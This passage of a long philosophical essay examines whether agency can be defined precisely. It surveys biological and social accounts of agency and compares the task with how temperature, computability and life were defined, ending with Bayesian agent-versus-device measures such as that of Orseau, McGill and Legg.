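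DiFrisco and Gawne's example of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, is harder to answer. The males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding in the gut, and die soon afterwards. In experiments, males kept away from females lived longer. Sultan's paper defines a goal as a state that a system tends to reach or maintain by "making adaptive responses", and DiFrisco and Gawne ask whether this behaviour, which looks self-destructive to a human observer, is adaptive. They think biologists can only find out by counting offspring, and in that case natural selection explains the behaviour.

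They also argue that agency cannot be a variable in an experiment. A biologist who wants to know why wounds heal can block a signalling molecule and see what happens, but cannot remove an animal's agency while leaving its parts alone. Talk of choice has a similar problem. The bacterium *E. coli* turns on a set of genes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe this as a system with two stable states rather than as a decision, because the first description comes with models that biologists can test. If switching between stable states were enough for choice, heated fluids would also make choices, because they switch between stable patterns of flow.

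In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball criticises DiFrisco and Gawne for treating agency as a rival theory of why organisms behave as they do. He calls this a category error because, in his view, agency is the name of something that needs explaining. By their reasoning, he says, scientists could stop talking about photosynthesis and discuss only light absorption and electron transfers, or stop talking about melting ice and discuss only hydrogen bonds. He accepts that agency arises from evolved mechanisms and that some of its defenders have claimed too much.

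Ball's main example is a fox chasing a hare. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it does not predict which way a hare will turn, or whether a hungry fox will stay behind to guard its young. Whatever the fox does, someone can find an adaptive reason for it afterwards. Ball thinks a theory of agency could explain how an animal sets its immediate goals, ranks them and resolves conflicts between them. He thinks some of the same questions apply to a virus tracking a bacterium.

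This is a good reply to anyone who thinks agency is unreal because it has mechanisms. It is less effective against DiFrisco and Gawne, who hold that the study of mechanisms, not natural selection, explains how a hare turns. The two sides still disagree about whether the hare, the virus and the bacterium have enough in common for a general theory of all three to be useful. DiFrisco and Gawne doubt it, and end by challenging the other side to show what the concept can do for research that existing methods cannot do better.

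Nobody seems to have met this challenge yet. Ball himself says in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that there is no proper theory of agency. He compares agency with photosynthesis, but biologists know what goes into photosynthesis and what comes out, and can measure how fast it happens. They don't yet have this for agency. Henry Potter, who works on agency with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, told Quanta Magazine that the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to find ways to measure its different dimensions. In the same essay, the philosopher Samir Okasha says that "agency" often seems to be a fancy name for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions. Sultan denies that her view involves anything beyond physical processes, and thinks the claim that agency is widespread can be tested.

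The concept has more modest uses. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. They also warn that such explanations can leave things out. Fulda sets a higher standard in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, which is that a scientifically respectable account should locate agency among the causes of what organisms do and show that biology cannot explain its phenomena without it. A convenient shorthand could have the benefits Bourrat and Barron describe and still fail Fulda's second requirement.

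DiFrisco and Gawne therefore have a strong case against one kind of biological agency, but not against every definition of agency. They explicitly set aside the AI textbook's sense of "agent" and the economist's sense, in which an agent is something that maximises utility. They also say that some biologists define agents as cells whose parts keep one another going. DiFrisco and Gawne don't object to the science behind this definition, but they doubt that it needs the word "agent".

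### Agency as a social relation

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue from sociology and linguistic anthropology that agency is a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to things, in social life. They reject the assumption, shared by the critics discussed so far, that agency, if it exists, is a property of the agent. On their view, it makes no sense to ask how much agency a program has, and researchers should instead ask when people start treating it as an agent, who does so and what follows.

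Some of Timaite and Castelle's evidence comes from grammar. In some languages, speakers mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In Samoan, such marking can sometimes show whom a speaker sees as responsible for an event. People within one culture also disagree about what counts as an agent. In a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff that Timaite and Castelle cite, some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not.

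Timaite and Castelle compare six definitions from 1990s AI research, using a framework from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. The framework has two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being praised or blamed for the behaviour, having a right to it and having a duty to do it. All six definitions include control and design. Five include nothing else from the framework, while the sixth, by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, also includes anticipation and duty. Timaite and Castelle chose the six as typical examples, so the count does not measure how common such definitions are.

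They conclude that the concept of agency in this research is incoherent if accountability is fundamental to agency. A roboticist who does not accept that condition has no reason to accept the conclusion. The framework they borrow also counts against the stronger claim that agency is purely a matter of attribution. Flexibility is a capacity for producing behaviour, whether one individual has it or several people and machines have it jointly, so someone could study it in a robot without asking what anybody thinks of the robot.

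The bacterium is a clear counterexample to the view that all agency is social. It swims towards food when nobody is watching and nobody will ever hold it to account. A defender of the social view could reply that this is mere behaviour, and becomes agency only when someone treats it as agency. The two sides would then be using "agency" in different senses, as with Carnap's two senses of "confirms".

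Disagreement between observers doesn't settle the issue either. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient is ill, but it doesn't follow that illness exists only in their opinions. It would be hard to hold things accountable sensibly without some facts about them. A fine may change how a corporation behaves, but it won't change how a thermostat behaves, however many people regard the thermostat as an agent.

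For corporations, though, the social view is very plausible. A company can sign contracts and be sued because the law gives it that status, which no measurement of its internal workings would reveal. The objections also do not undermine Timaite and Castelle's political worry. Companies that sell AI systems may gain from describing them as agents, since blame for harm could then shift from the company to the system. A definition based only on flexibility would not help prevent this, because it does not specify who is responsible for the results. For instance, an exact measure of a self-driving car's flexibility would not determine whether the person behind the wheel or the manufacturer is responsible for a crash.

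### Origins and general solutions

A common reply to arguments of this kind is that a concept's origin does not settle its worth. People got their ideas of hot and cold from touch, long before physicists defined temperature. The reply is correct, but the critic can drop every claim about how the concept of agency arose and still rely on the premise that its features can occur separately.

A better reply is that the features may not vary as independently as the critic thinks. Under *Agency is not a natural kind*, a commenter argued that evolution makes agency a fairly natural concept, especially for organisms that can move, sense and manipulate things. The idea is that natural selection repeatedly produces similar solutions to the same problems. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, and the same aerodynamics applies to all of them. Perhaps anything that has to reach a goal in a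 changing world needs to sense its surroundings, keep some internal record of them and adjust its behaviour. Even *E. coli* has a molecule whose concentration roughly tracks how fast the sugar around it is changing as it swims. If these abilities are needed that widely, the everyday concept may describe a general solution, although people have only ever used it for local cases.

This reply supports part of the bundle. A chess program has to take in the position and choose moves that lead towards winning, but it doesn't have to keep itself running, because engineers do that. Most programs don't have the problem that self-maintenance solves for organisms, so one would expect sensing, goals and adjustment to occur together quite widely, with self-maintenance found mainly in living things. The essay's author replied that evolution often produces solutions that are merely good enough, so goal-directedness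 may remain imperfect however long evolution continues. That is a reasonable caution about ideal agents, but it doesn't count against a definition that allows for degrees.

DiFrisco and Gawne object to treating agency as a matter of degree, at least when the concept comes from human psychology. They point out that the wingless ancestors of birds could not fly "to a lesser degree", and that saying they could would not explain how flight evolved. But some abilities do begin in a weaker form. An animal with a patch of light-sensitive cells can tell light from shade, and it seems fair to say that it sees a little. Whether agency is more like flight or sight depends on which capacity a definition picks out, so the analogy with flight cannot rule out degrees of agency before a definition is chosen.

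### Starting from insects

The philosopher Don Ross accepts that adult humans are a bad starting point but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), he proposes taking simple systems with goals and feedback, such as insects, as the standard cases of agency. People would then be agents only "by extension", as countries and corporations are. Ross thinks this lets theorists apply the concept more consistently.

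Theorists who hold the standard philosophical account start with a person who acts for reasons and struggle to say how much of this applies to an ant. Ross treats the ant as the easy case and has to explain how something as complicated as a person resembles it. DiFrisco and Gawne would instead reserve the term "agency" for humans and perhaps other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates. But they agree with Ross that a concept centred on people does not apply easily to simple organisms.

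By Carnap's criteria, Ross gives up some similarity for exactness and perhaps fruitfulness. Strawson would presumably say that Ross has changed the subject. Ross might answer with a point from his later work on the philosophy of economics, where he says he has never heard anyone insist that physicists give up fields and go back to generalising about rocks and tables (Ross 2012). Scientific categories often differ from everyday ones, and this is no objection to them if they work better.

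Insects, however, also have a bundle of properties. An ant has a body, senses and the means to maintain itself, and it can learn, so a theorist still has to say which of these make it an agent. Ross's answer is goals and feedback. A thermostat also has feedback, so anyone who thinks it has the goal of keeping a room warm must count it as an agent or add another condition. Ross can accept the thermostat as an agent more easily than most, because he isn't trying to match ordinary usage. But then the argument doesn't apply to his proposal because he has replaced the everyday concept, so his proposal doesn't support formalising that concept as it stands.

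### Predicting AI systems

Some AI safety researchers defend the concept because they expect to need it. They think many kinds of AI system may come to behave like agents once they are capable enough, even if their builders didn't intend it, and that modelling these systems as agents may be the simplest way to predict them. Even someone who wants to build only tools would need to know what an agent is to avoid building one by accident.

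A chess program illustrates the first point. Its opponents do well to assume that it is trying to win, because they could not hope to trace its calculations by hand, but they can assume this without a definition of agency. The example therefore supports using the concept, not formalising it. The risk of building an agent by accident is a better argument for an exact definition, because intuition may fail when nobody meant to build an agent and the system does not look like one.

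*Agency is not a natural kind* answers with a story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who is said to have told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule trying to kick them. Imagining that the uranium wanted to explode helped people handle it safely, and did no harm because uranium behaves the same way whatever anyone thinks about it. What people think about AI systems may affect how those systems behave, because they learn from text that people write, and developers choose training methods according to what they expect the systems to be. The paper suggests that if everyone describes AI systems as relentless pursuers of goals, the description may help to make them so.

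A commenter replied that researchers do not get to choose, because companies have strong economic reasons to build systems that pursue goals, such as running a business, so safety researchers have to prepare for them. The author accepted that these incentives exist but thought they weren't the only ones, since people also care about status and reputation, and most have some altruistic motives. The author also admitted having no alternative proposal yet. The claim that descriptions shape AI systems could in principle be tested by training otherwise similar systems on different accounts of what AI is like. Without such evidence, the possibility that a description is self-fulfilling is a reason to talk about agents carefully, but not much of a reason to avoid defining them.

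### Whether to expect a clean theory of bounded agents

Even people who want a theory of agency disagree about how tidy it will be. *We are confused about agency*, an online post about the culture of agent foundations research, takes its title from a slogan common in that field. The post argues that the slogan is probably wrong, with about 65 per cent confidence. Statistics, economics, game theory and computer science already offer powerful concepts for describing agents. The post compares agency to life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms, and argues that researchers should say what specifically confuses them, such as what it would take for a system to accept correction reliably.

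Much of the discussion beneath the post is about bounded agents, which, like all real agents, have limited time, memory and computing power. The author believes that maximising expected utility works well as a theory of ideal agents, which have no such limits, but sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of bounded ones. There might just be different models for different aspects of agency. One critic replied that the anomalies in the present theory are clues to a better one, much as anomalies in older ideas of space and time led to Einstein's. The author answered that most scientific progress outside physics doesn't happen that way.

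Another participant appealed to a correspondence principle, under which a theory of agents with a bound b on their resources should turn into the theory of ideal agents as b grows without limit. The author pointed out that this is a test for any clean theory of bounded agents and no evidence that there is one. For example, a chess program that looks b moves ahead and then guesses how good the resulting position is will approach perfect play as b increases. So will a program with a completely different way of guessing. At any realistic b the two may choose different moves, so we learn almost nothing about either program from the limit they share.

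The critics fairly object that present untidiness is weak evidence about the future. One of them noted that biology would also have looked like a mass of special cases before Darwin. The author's comparison with life therefore supports the argument less than it first seems to, since evolution and genetics did unify much of that variety. But they did so without supplying an exact definition of life, and a theory of agency might likewise consist of a few strong principles with no sharp line around the things they apply to.

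One participant thought of agents as an empirical cluster of things that learn and plan to reach narrow targets, and thought a sharp definition was neither likely nor needed. Given a list of test cases, the same person counted a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, called a thermostat a very weak agent or none at all, and said that treating the United Kingdom as an agent was sometimes useful and sometimes not. Another participant objected that people who give up rigour also give up a great deal in AI safety. The reply was that only some approaches to safety need a precise definition.

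A more radical view in the same discussion is that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings exists only in the observer's model, so no definition could be independent of the observer. The counterargument was that the bonds within a chair are far stronger than those between the chair and the floor, however anyone describes them. Similarly, when two people exchange comments online, far more information flows within each brain than between the two. Researchers can measure such differences, which may not produce one correct boundary for an ant colony or a corporation but can make some boundaries much better than others.

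## How temperature, computation and life were defined

Both sides of the argument about agency appeal to earlier attempts to make a concept exact. Physicists turned the feeling of warmth into temperature, and mathematicians turned the idea of following a rule mechanically into computability. Biologists, however, have proposed definitions of life for decades without agreeing on one.

### From felt warmth to thermometers

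If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, a tube of fluid that rises as it warms but has no numbered scale, gives the same reading throughout the lukewarm water, and people trust it over their hands. At first, though, almost their only reason to trust it was that the fluid usually rose when things felt hotter.

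NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang's 2004 book, covers his account of how an instrument can correct the sense that justified it. On Chang's view, a new standard has to agree well enough with the old one but can overrule it in some cases. The thermoscope agrees with touch about snow and candle flames, and it is consistent where touch contradicts itself. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and serves some purpose better, so it can correct the earlier stage.

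To mark a scale on the tube, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman used his own standard. Proposals from the period included melting butter, deep cellars and the hottest water a hand could bear. The boiling point of water, which seemed better, varied more than people thought. After Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, the water did not boil until 112.2°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish preferred to measure the steam, whose temperature was steadier. John Aitken later found that steam could cool below its supposed fixed point without condensing if the air contained no dust. The steam point worked because, as Chang points out, air on earth is nearly always dusty,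 and it was good enough for the research that eventually revealed its limits.

Thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at two fixed points, marked 0 and 100, and still disagree between them. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26, according to figures in the NYU notes. Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature would require already knowing the temperature.

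In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat, by requiring those of the same type to agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because two made from different kinds of glass read 354.0 and 360.5 degrees when an air thermometer read 350. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 of a degree. This made air the best available standard, but it did not show that air gave the true temperature. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320 degrees.

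### A scale that does not depend on any substance

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was not satisfied with air. Thomson, in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, called the existing scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a definition that did not mention any particular substance, and he found one in Sadi Carnot's theory of an ideal engine, which produces work as heat passes from a hot place to a cold one. The engine's efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. In Thomson's version of 1854,

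T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

where Q₁ is the heat the engine takes in at the hot place and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at the cold place. If it takes in 400 joules and gives out 300, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3. In modern units, a cold place at 300 kelvin would mean a hot place at 400.

Nobody can build this engine because it would have to run without friction or wasted heat. Thomson and James Joule therefore forced real gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, so any cooling showed how far the real gas was from ideal. They calculated that an air thermometer read about 0.4 of a degree too low at 300 degrees. Their formula required absolute temperatures, which they did not yet have, so they used air-thermometer readings instead. According to the NYU notes, later physicists could put the corrected values back into the formula and repeat the calculation,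 ideally with a smaller correction each time.

The theory behind the definition also changed. In 1848 Thomson thought that converting heat into work was probably impossible. Joule's experiments changed his mind, and he revised the definition. So an exact definition can be worth having even if it rests on a partly mistaken theory, provided people are willing to revise it.

The new concept also explained why touch misjudges temperature. Christensen's *Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics* describes Ernst Heinrich Weber's 1846 proposal that the body registers changes from the skin's own temperature. Lukewarm water feels different to the two hands because they start at different temperatures. Physicists had also separated temperature from heat, which people conflate in everyday talk about hot things. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about as much heat as warming a kilogram of water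 by 79 degrees, but the temperature does not rise while the ice melts.

### When measurements agree and when they don't

Mercury thermometers don't work at temperatures where mercury boils and glass softens, so people needed other instruments. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured how much pieces of clay shrank in a furnace. His rivals measured how long a hot object took to cool, how much ice it melted or how much it warmed cold water. Barwich and Chang (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, report that several other methods agreed reasonably well with each other but not with Wedgwood's, so scientists dropped his. Such agreement is good evidence because the methods depend on different physical effects and are unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount.

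Exact equations don't guarantee such agreement. Some eighteenth-century theorists thought that heat was a substance called caloric, and that the amount in a body equalled its heat capacity multiplied by its absolute temperature. When Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace used this equation to calculate absolute zero from experiments, they got answers ranging from −600°C to −14,000°C. The true figure is about −273°C. The scatter in their results was a sign that something was wrong with the equation.

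Tests can also disagree because they measure different things. Barwich and Chang compare two tests of the sense of smell. One gives a single score, while the other separately tests how faint a smell a person can detect, whether they can tell smells apart and whether they can name them. Some patients who have had part of the brain removed are worse at identifying smells but can still detect equally faint ones. For these patients, a single score would hide the most useful information. A single score for agency might have the same fault if, say, persistence and learning vary separately.

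### Turing's clerk

Mathematicians in the 1930s wanted to know what an effective method could achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the right result in finitely many steps, and could in principle be carried out by an unaided human. Nobody needed a definition to recognise long multiplication as an effective method. But David Hilbert had asked for a method that would decide whether any given statement of logic is provable, and showing that no such method exists requires proving something about all possible methods, including those nobody has thought of.

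Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, defined computation by analysing how a clerk calculates on squared paper. He argued that the clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. At each step the clerk can change a symbol, look at a nearby square and enter a new state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the clerk does. Turing then replaced the paper with a long tape, and the clerk with a machine that does the same things.

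To add 1 to a binary number, for example, such a machine starts at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) by changing the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1. Turing used machines that take equally simple steps to prove that the method Hilbert sought does not exist.

Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion about Hilbert's problem slightly earlier by another route. He proposed that the effectively calculable functions are the recursive functions, a class that Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand had defined, or equivalently the functions definable in his own lambda calculus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Church and Stephen Kleene had proved that these two classes are the same. Turing called Church's concept "very differently defined" from his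 own, but proved that the two were equivalent. All three definitions pick out exactly the same functions, which would be surprising if the definitions were arbitrary.

This agreement did not prove that anyone had captured the original idea, because every definition could have left out the same methods. Gödel was unconvinced by Church's proposal. Szabo, in *Human and Machine Computation*, argues that Turing's work was persuasive because it analysed the human calculator directly. Church wrote in his 1937 review of Turing's paper that it made the connection with ordinary effectiveness immediately evident, and Gödel eventually accepted Turing's account too. The proofs of equivalence showed that the different definitions described the same concept, and Turing's analysis gave a reason to think this was what mathematicians had meant all along.

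A different kind of mathematical support for a definition is a proof that only that definition meets certain requirements. *Math that clicks*, an online essay on how to recognise good formalisations, uses information as its example. Events that are certain should carry no information, less likely events should carry more, and the information in independent events should add up. Up to a choice of unit, the only reasonable measure that satisfies these conditions is −log p, where p is the event's probability. Using logarithms to base 2, an event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and an independent event with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits. Both happen together with probability 1/8, which gives 3 bits, the sum of the two. People who dislike the measure have to say which requirement they reject, and that is usually easier to argue about than the whole definition.

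### Life before a theory of life

Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, argue that scientists cannot expect to settle the definition of life until they have a general theory of living things. Definitions based on metabolism have trouble excluding fire, and those based on thermodynamics have trouble excluding crystals. A popular definition by the biochemist Gerald Joyce requires a self-sustaining chemical system that can undergo Darwinian evolution, but a mule is alive even though it cannot reproduce. Calling the mule a living entity but not "life" would save the definition, but Cleland and Chyba say that this distinction needs some other justification.

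They argue that the problem arises because a definition spells out a concept that people already have. This is enough for "bachelor", because being a bachelor is just meeting the conditions people have in mind, but it isn't enough for "water". Before molecular theory, people could list water's observable properties, such as being transparent and dissolving things, and argue about which ones mattered. Alchemists emphasised dissolving, and called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or strong water. Studying their concept of water more carefully would not have led them to discover that water is H₂O, because they had no concept of a molecule.

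Cleland and Chyba accept that life may not be a natural kind, in which case defining it is just a choice about language. If it is a natural kind, they think researchers should look for a theory of life by trying to make living systems in the laboratory and searching for life beyond Earth.

Researchers on both projects need a rough idea of what to look for, which is the main reason for keeping working definitions. Benner (2021), in *Universal Theory of Life, a debate*, describes laboratory work on cell-based systems that are capable of Darwinian evolution but use genetic molecules different from ordinary DNA. Joyce's definition gives this work a target, even if it is wrong about mules. Primordial Scoop's *Thoughts on Benner's “Life, the Universe, and the Scientific Method”* (2022) objects that Benner's combination of theory and definition is too vague to improve our understanding of life,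 and questions whether it can explain why living things sustain themselves for so long. That may be right, but a definition can guide experiments without explaining everything about life.

The Viking landers' search for life on Mars in 1976 is a better reason for caution. The head of the biology team said that the results of one experiment, taken alone, would almost certainly have counted as presumptive evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, which strongly influenced the verdict that there was no life. Cleland and Chyba point out that this instrument wasn't designed to detect life, and was used that way because researchers were in effect relying on a biochemical definition of life. It now appears that the instrument could have missed a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. The definition made the search possible, but researchers put too much weight on a negative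 result.

Some scientists would rather drop the word "life", much as some biologists would drop "agency" when discussing bacteria. Cleland (2022), in *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology*, replies that replacing a concept based on observation with the terms of a current theory assumes that the theory will last. Her warning also applies to defining agency in terms of today's decision theory. The risk looks manageable, though, because Thomson replaced a faulty definition of temperature without having to discard the old thermometer readings.

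### A recipe for making concepts mathematical

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a general procedure in *3C’s*. They intend it for concepts that people can already communicate about fairly well, and they want definitions that stay reliable even when someone is trying hard to exploit them. Their example is purpose, as in the purpose of a heart. The procedure has three steps:

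1. *Cognition.* Choose a model of your own mind, such as a Bayesian one, and describe within it what you are doing when you apply the concept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that to see a heart as having the purpose of pumping blood is to model it as something that has been optimised to do so.
2. *Convergence.* Look for a pattern in the world that leads different people to apply the concept to the same things, and try to prove that many kinds of mind would recognise it. People could tell that a heron was well designed for something long before they knew about evolution. The suggested pattern is that many of the heron's parts are in improbable states, all of which help it to survive.
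3. *Corroboration.* Derive further consequences of the pattern and check that they fit the concept. This guards against having found a real pattern that is the wrong one. Here, one would try to prove that systems show the pattern roughly when, and only when, something has optimised them.

If the second step produces no candidate pattern, the researcher returns to the first. If minds would not generally recognise a candidate, or if it fails the third step, the researcher looks for another. Sometimes the intuition has to change. Wentworth and Lorell joke that it takes magic to find out whether the intuition, the model of the mind or the description is at fault, so the recipe organises the work but does not make it automatic.

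A commenter asked how the method would distinguish a beak that evolved for eating certain foods from one that grew large by genetic accident. The reply was to check whether the bird's other features suit the same food. If selection shaped a beak for cracking seeds, its shape should suit the task as well as its size, whereas a single accident is unlikely to produce several such features. Another commenter preferred to set existing concepts aside and look for useful patterns directly, because the original concept might turn out to be irrelevant. This approach is closer to replacing a concept than to explicating it.

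Like Turing's work, the recipe starts from what a person does, but Turing analysed how a clerk calculates, not what happens in someone who judges a method to be effective. With temperature, the order was almost the opposite, since people were using thermometers long before Weber explained how skin responds to warmth. So a good account of the everyday concept can help at the start, but it isn't always necessary.

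Inverse planning, which models how observers infer goals from movement, could serve as a first attempt at the cognition step for agency. But surveys of how people think about minds suggest that "agency" covers several concepts. If it does, researchers would have to follow the recipe separately for each. Convergence would probably also be harder to show for chatbots than for dogs, because people disagree about chatbots.

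### Comparing agency with the right history

Defenders of formal work on agency often cite Turing, who developed a theory of computation without experiments and before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. They can also cite temperature, a crude everyday concept that physicists eventually made exact. Sceptics more often compare agency to life, as *We are confused about agency* does. Others expect agents to be like complex systems, where researchers can prove a few results but have to learn the rest by observation and simulation.

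The comparison with Turing makes agency look more ready for formalisation than it is, because "effective" was already a technical term when he defined it and mathematicians largely agreed about the examples. People agree less about whether thermostats, ant colonies and corporations are agents. A narrower concept, such as the ability to reach a target despite disturbances, would be a closer match for effectiveness than the everyday concept of agency.

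Critics should compare agency with temperature at a similar stage. Agency may be closer to the thermometers Halley complained about in 1693 than to Thomson's scale, so it would be unreasonable to fault it for lacking an equivalent of that scale. But defenders can't assume that agency will follow the same path as temperature, because the caloric theorists were also trying to make heat exact, and famous successes are a biased sample of all attempts to formalise a concept.

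Evidence could make the choice of comparison less a matter of taste. Thermometry began with judgements of hotter and colder on which people mostly agreed, so researchers could ask people to rank a range of systems by how much they seem like agents and check how closely the rankings match. They could then test two measures of agency, built on different principles, on systems that neither was designed for. Matching results would be some evidence of a common quantity, while results that differed in a regular way might mean that the measures track separate quantities, as the smell tests do. A good measure should also help to explain people's mistakes. Heider and Simmel's triangles look like agents although they have no goals, and a theory of agency ought to identify which features of their movement produce the illusion, much as Weber could explain why lukewarm water feels cool to one hand and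 warm to the other.

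## What formal definitions of agency measure

Researchers have proposed measures of agency that a computer can calculate, at least in small artificial worlds. Three of them are based on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, and each formalises a different part of it. They sometimes give different results for whether the same behaviour comes from an agent.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance is one of three strategies for predicting what a system will do, as jbkjr (2021) explains in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. Someone taking the physical stance would predict a chess program's next move from the state of every circuit and the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take far too long. On the design stance, they would ignore the circuits and assume that the program does what its programmers built it to do. On the intentional stance, they would treat the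 program as a rational agent. They would work out what it ought to believe (where the pieces are) and want (to win), then predict the move most likely to get it what it wants, given those beliefs. They would start by assuming perfect rationality and relax the assumption where the system falls short.

For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. This makes agency partly relative to the observer. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, and so don't need to think of people as agents. But jbkjr stresses that there is a fact about how well the strategy works for a given observer, because the patterns it relies on really are in the behaviour.

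Two objections from the comments under the post also apply to the formal definitions. One commenter described a metal ball that looks like an agent because a magnet is controlling it. An observer could predict the ball well by attributing goals to it, but the ball has none of its own, so the commenter thought that a system's inner workings should count too. Rohin Shah objected that past success in predicting a system by attributing goals to it doesn't explain why this would keep working in new situations, and arguments about the risks of AI depend on what systems will do in new situations. jbkjr replied that one could require the predictions to hold there as well, but agreed that this would take further assumptions about how the system works.

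Turning the stance into a calculation requires a rule for how a system with a given goal would behave and a baseline for judging the resulting predictions. The baseline matters because almost any prediction improves on a blind guess, but almost none is useful to someone who already has a complete physical description of the system.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goal-based explanations of a system's behaviour with mechanical ones. They use "device" to mean a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They describe an agent by the goal it pursues. Since one can describe any system either way, they calculate how probable the agent description is, given what the system did.

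The calculation requires a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a list of possible devices, a list of possible goals, and a model of the environment that determines the best actions for each goal. Agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes one of the best actions and sometimes takes another. Let G be the probability of the observed outputs if the system is an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and let D be their probability if it is a device, averaged over the possible devices. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

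P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

This extends inverse planning, which assumes that something is an agent and infers its goal, by also allowing for the possibility that there is no agent.

Suppose something on a line takes six steps right, towards food at the right-hand end. The list contains one device, which flips a fair coin to choose the direction of each step, and one agent, which steps towards the food 90 per cent of the time. The probability of these six steps is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, for the device and 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, for the agent. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the mover is the agent is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.016), or about 97 per cent.

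A third possible explanation is a device that always moves right, which predicts all six steps with certainty. If the three hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the agent's share falls to 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.016 + 1), or 34 per cent. Orseau and colleagues' rule gives agents as a class half the prior probability and splits the other half between the two devices, which raises the agent's share to 51 per cent. The mover's behaviour is the same in all three calculations, which differ only in the observer's list of explanations and their prior probabilities.

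More evidence can help. If someone moves the food to the left-hand end and the mover turns round and takes six steps to the left, that rules out the device that always moves right. The coin-flipper would take all twelve steps with probability 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096, and the agent with probability 0.9¹², or about 0.28. The probability of the agent hypothesis is then above 99.9 per cent on either choice of priors.

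But a device that follows the rule "if the food is on the right, step right; otherwise, step left" also predicts the turn. It predicts all twelve steps with certainty, and adding it to the list lowers the probability of the agent hypothesis to 46 per cent under Orseau's rule. If this device also makes a mistake on one step in ten, it gives every possible path the same probability as the agent does. No amount of watching could then tell the two apart, and the answer would depend entirely on the priors.

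Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". They regard a falling stone as a device, because Newtonian physics predicts its curved path and a desire to reach the ground would not explain the curve. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. They therefore think the network strongly invites description as an agent, which means that on their definition an agent does not have to plan.

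The method was tested on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The devices reacted to the square directly ahead and the triangle's last move. This gave 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so 4²⁴ (nearly 300 trillion) deterministic rules. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard to reach.

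In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation makes this path about a trillion times more probable than the agent explanation does. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the result strongly favoured the agent explanation. The list of possible goals matters just as much. A triangle that followed the walls was classed as a device, but the list did not include staying close to walls. The formula gave a 92 per cent probability that a randomly moving triangle was a device, although neither explanation predicted its path well. Because the formula only compares the two explanations, a high probability for one does not mean that it explains the path well.

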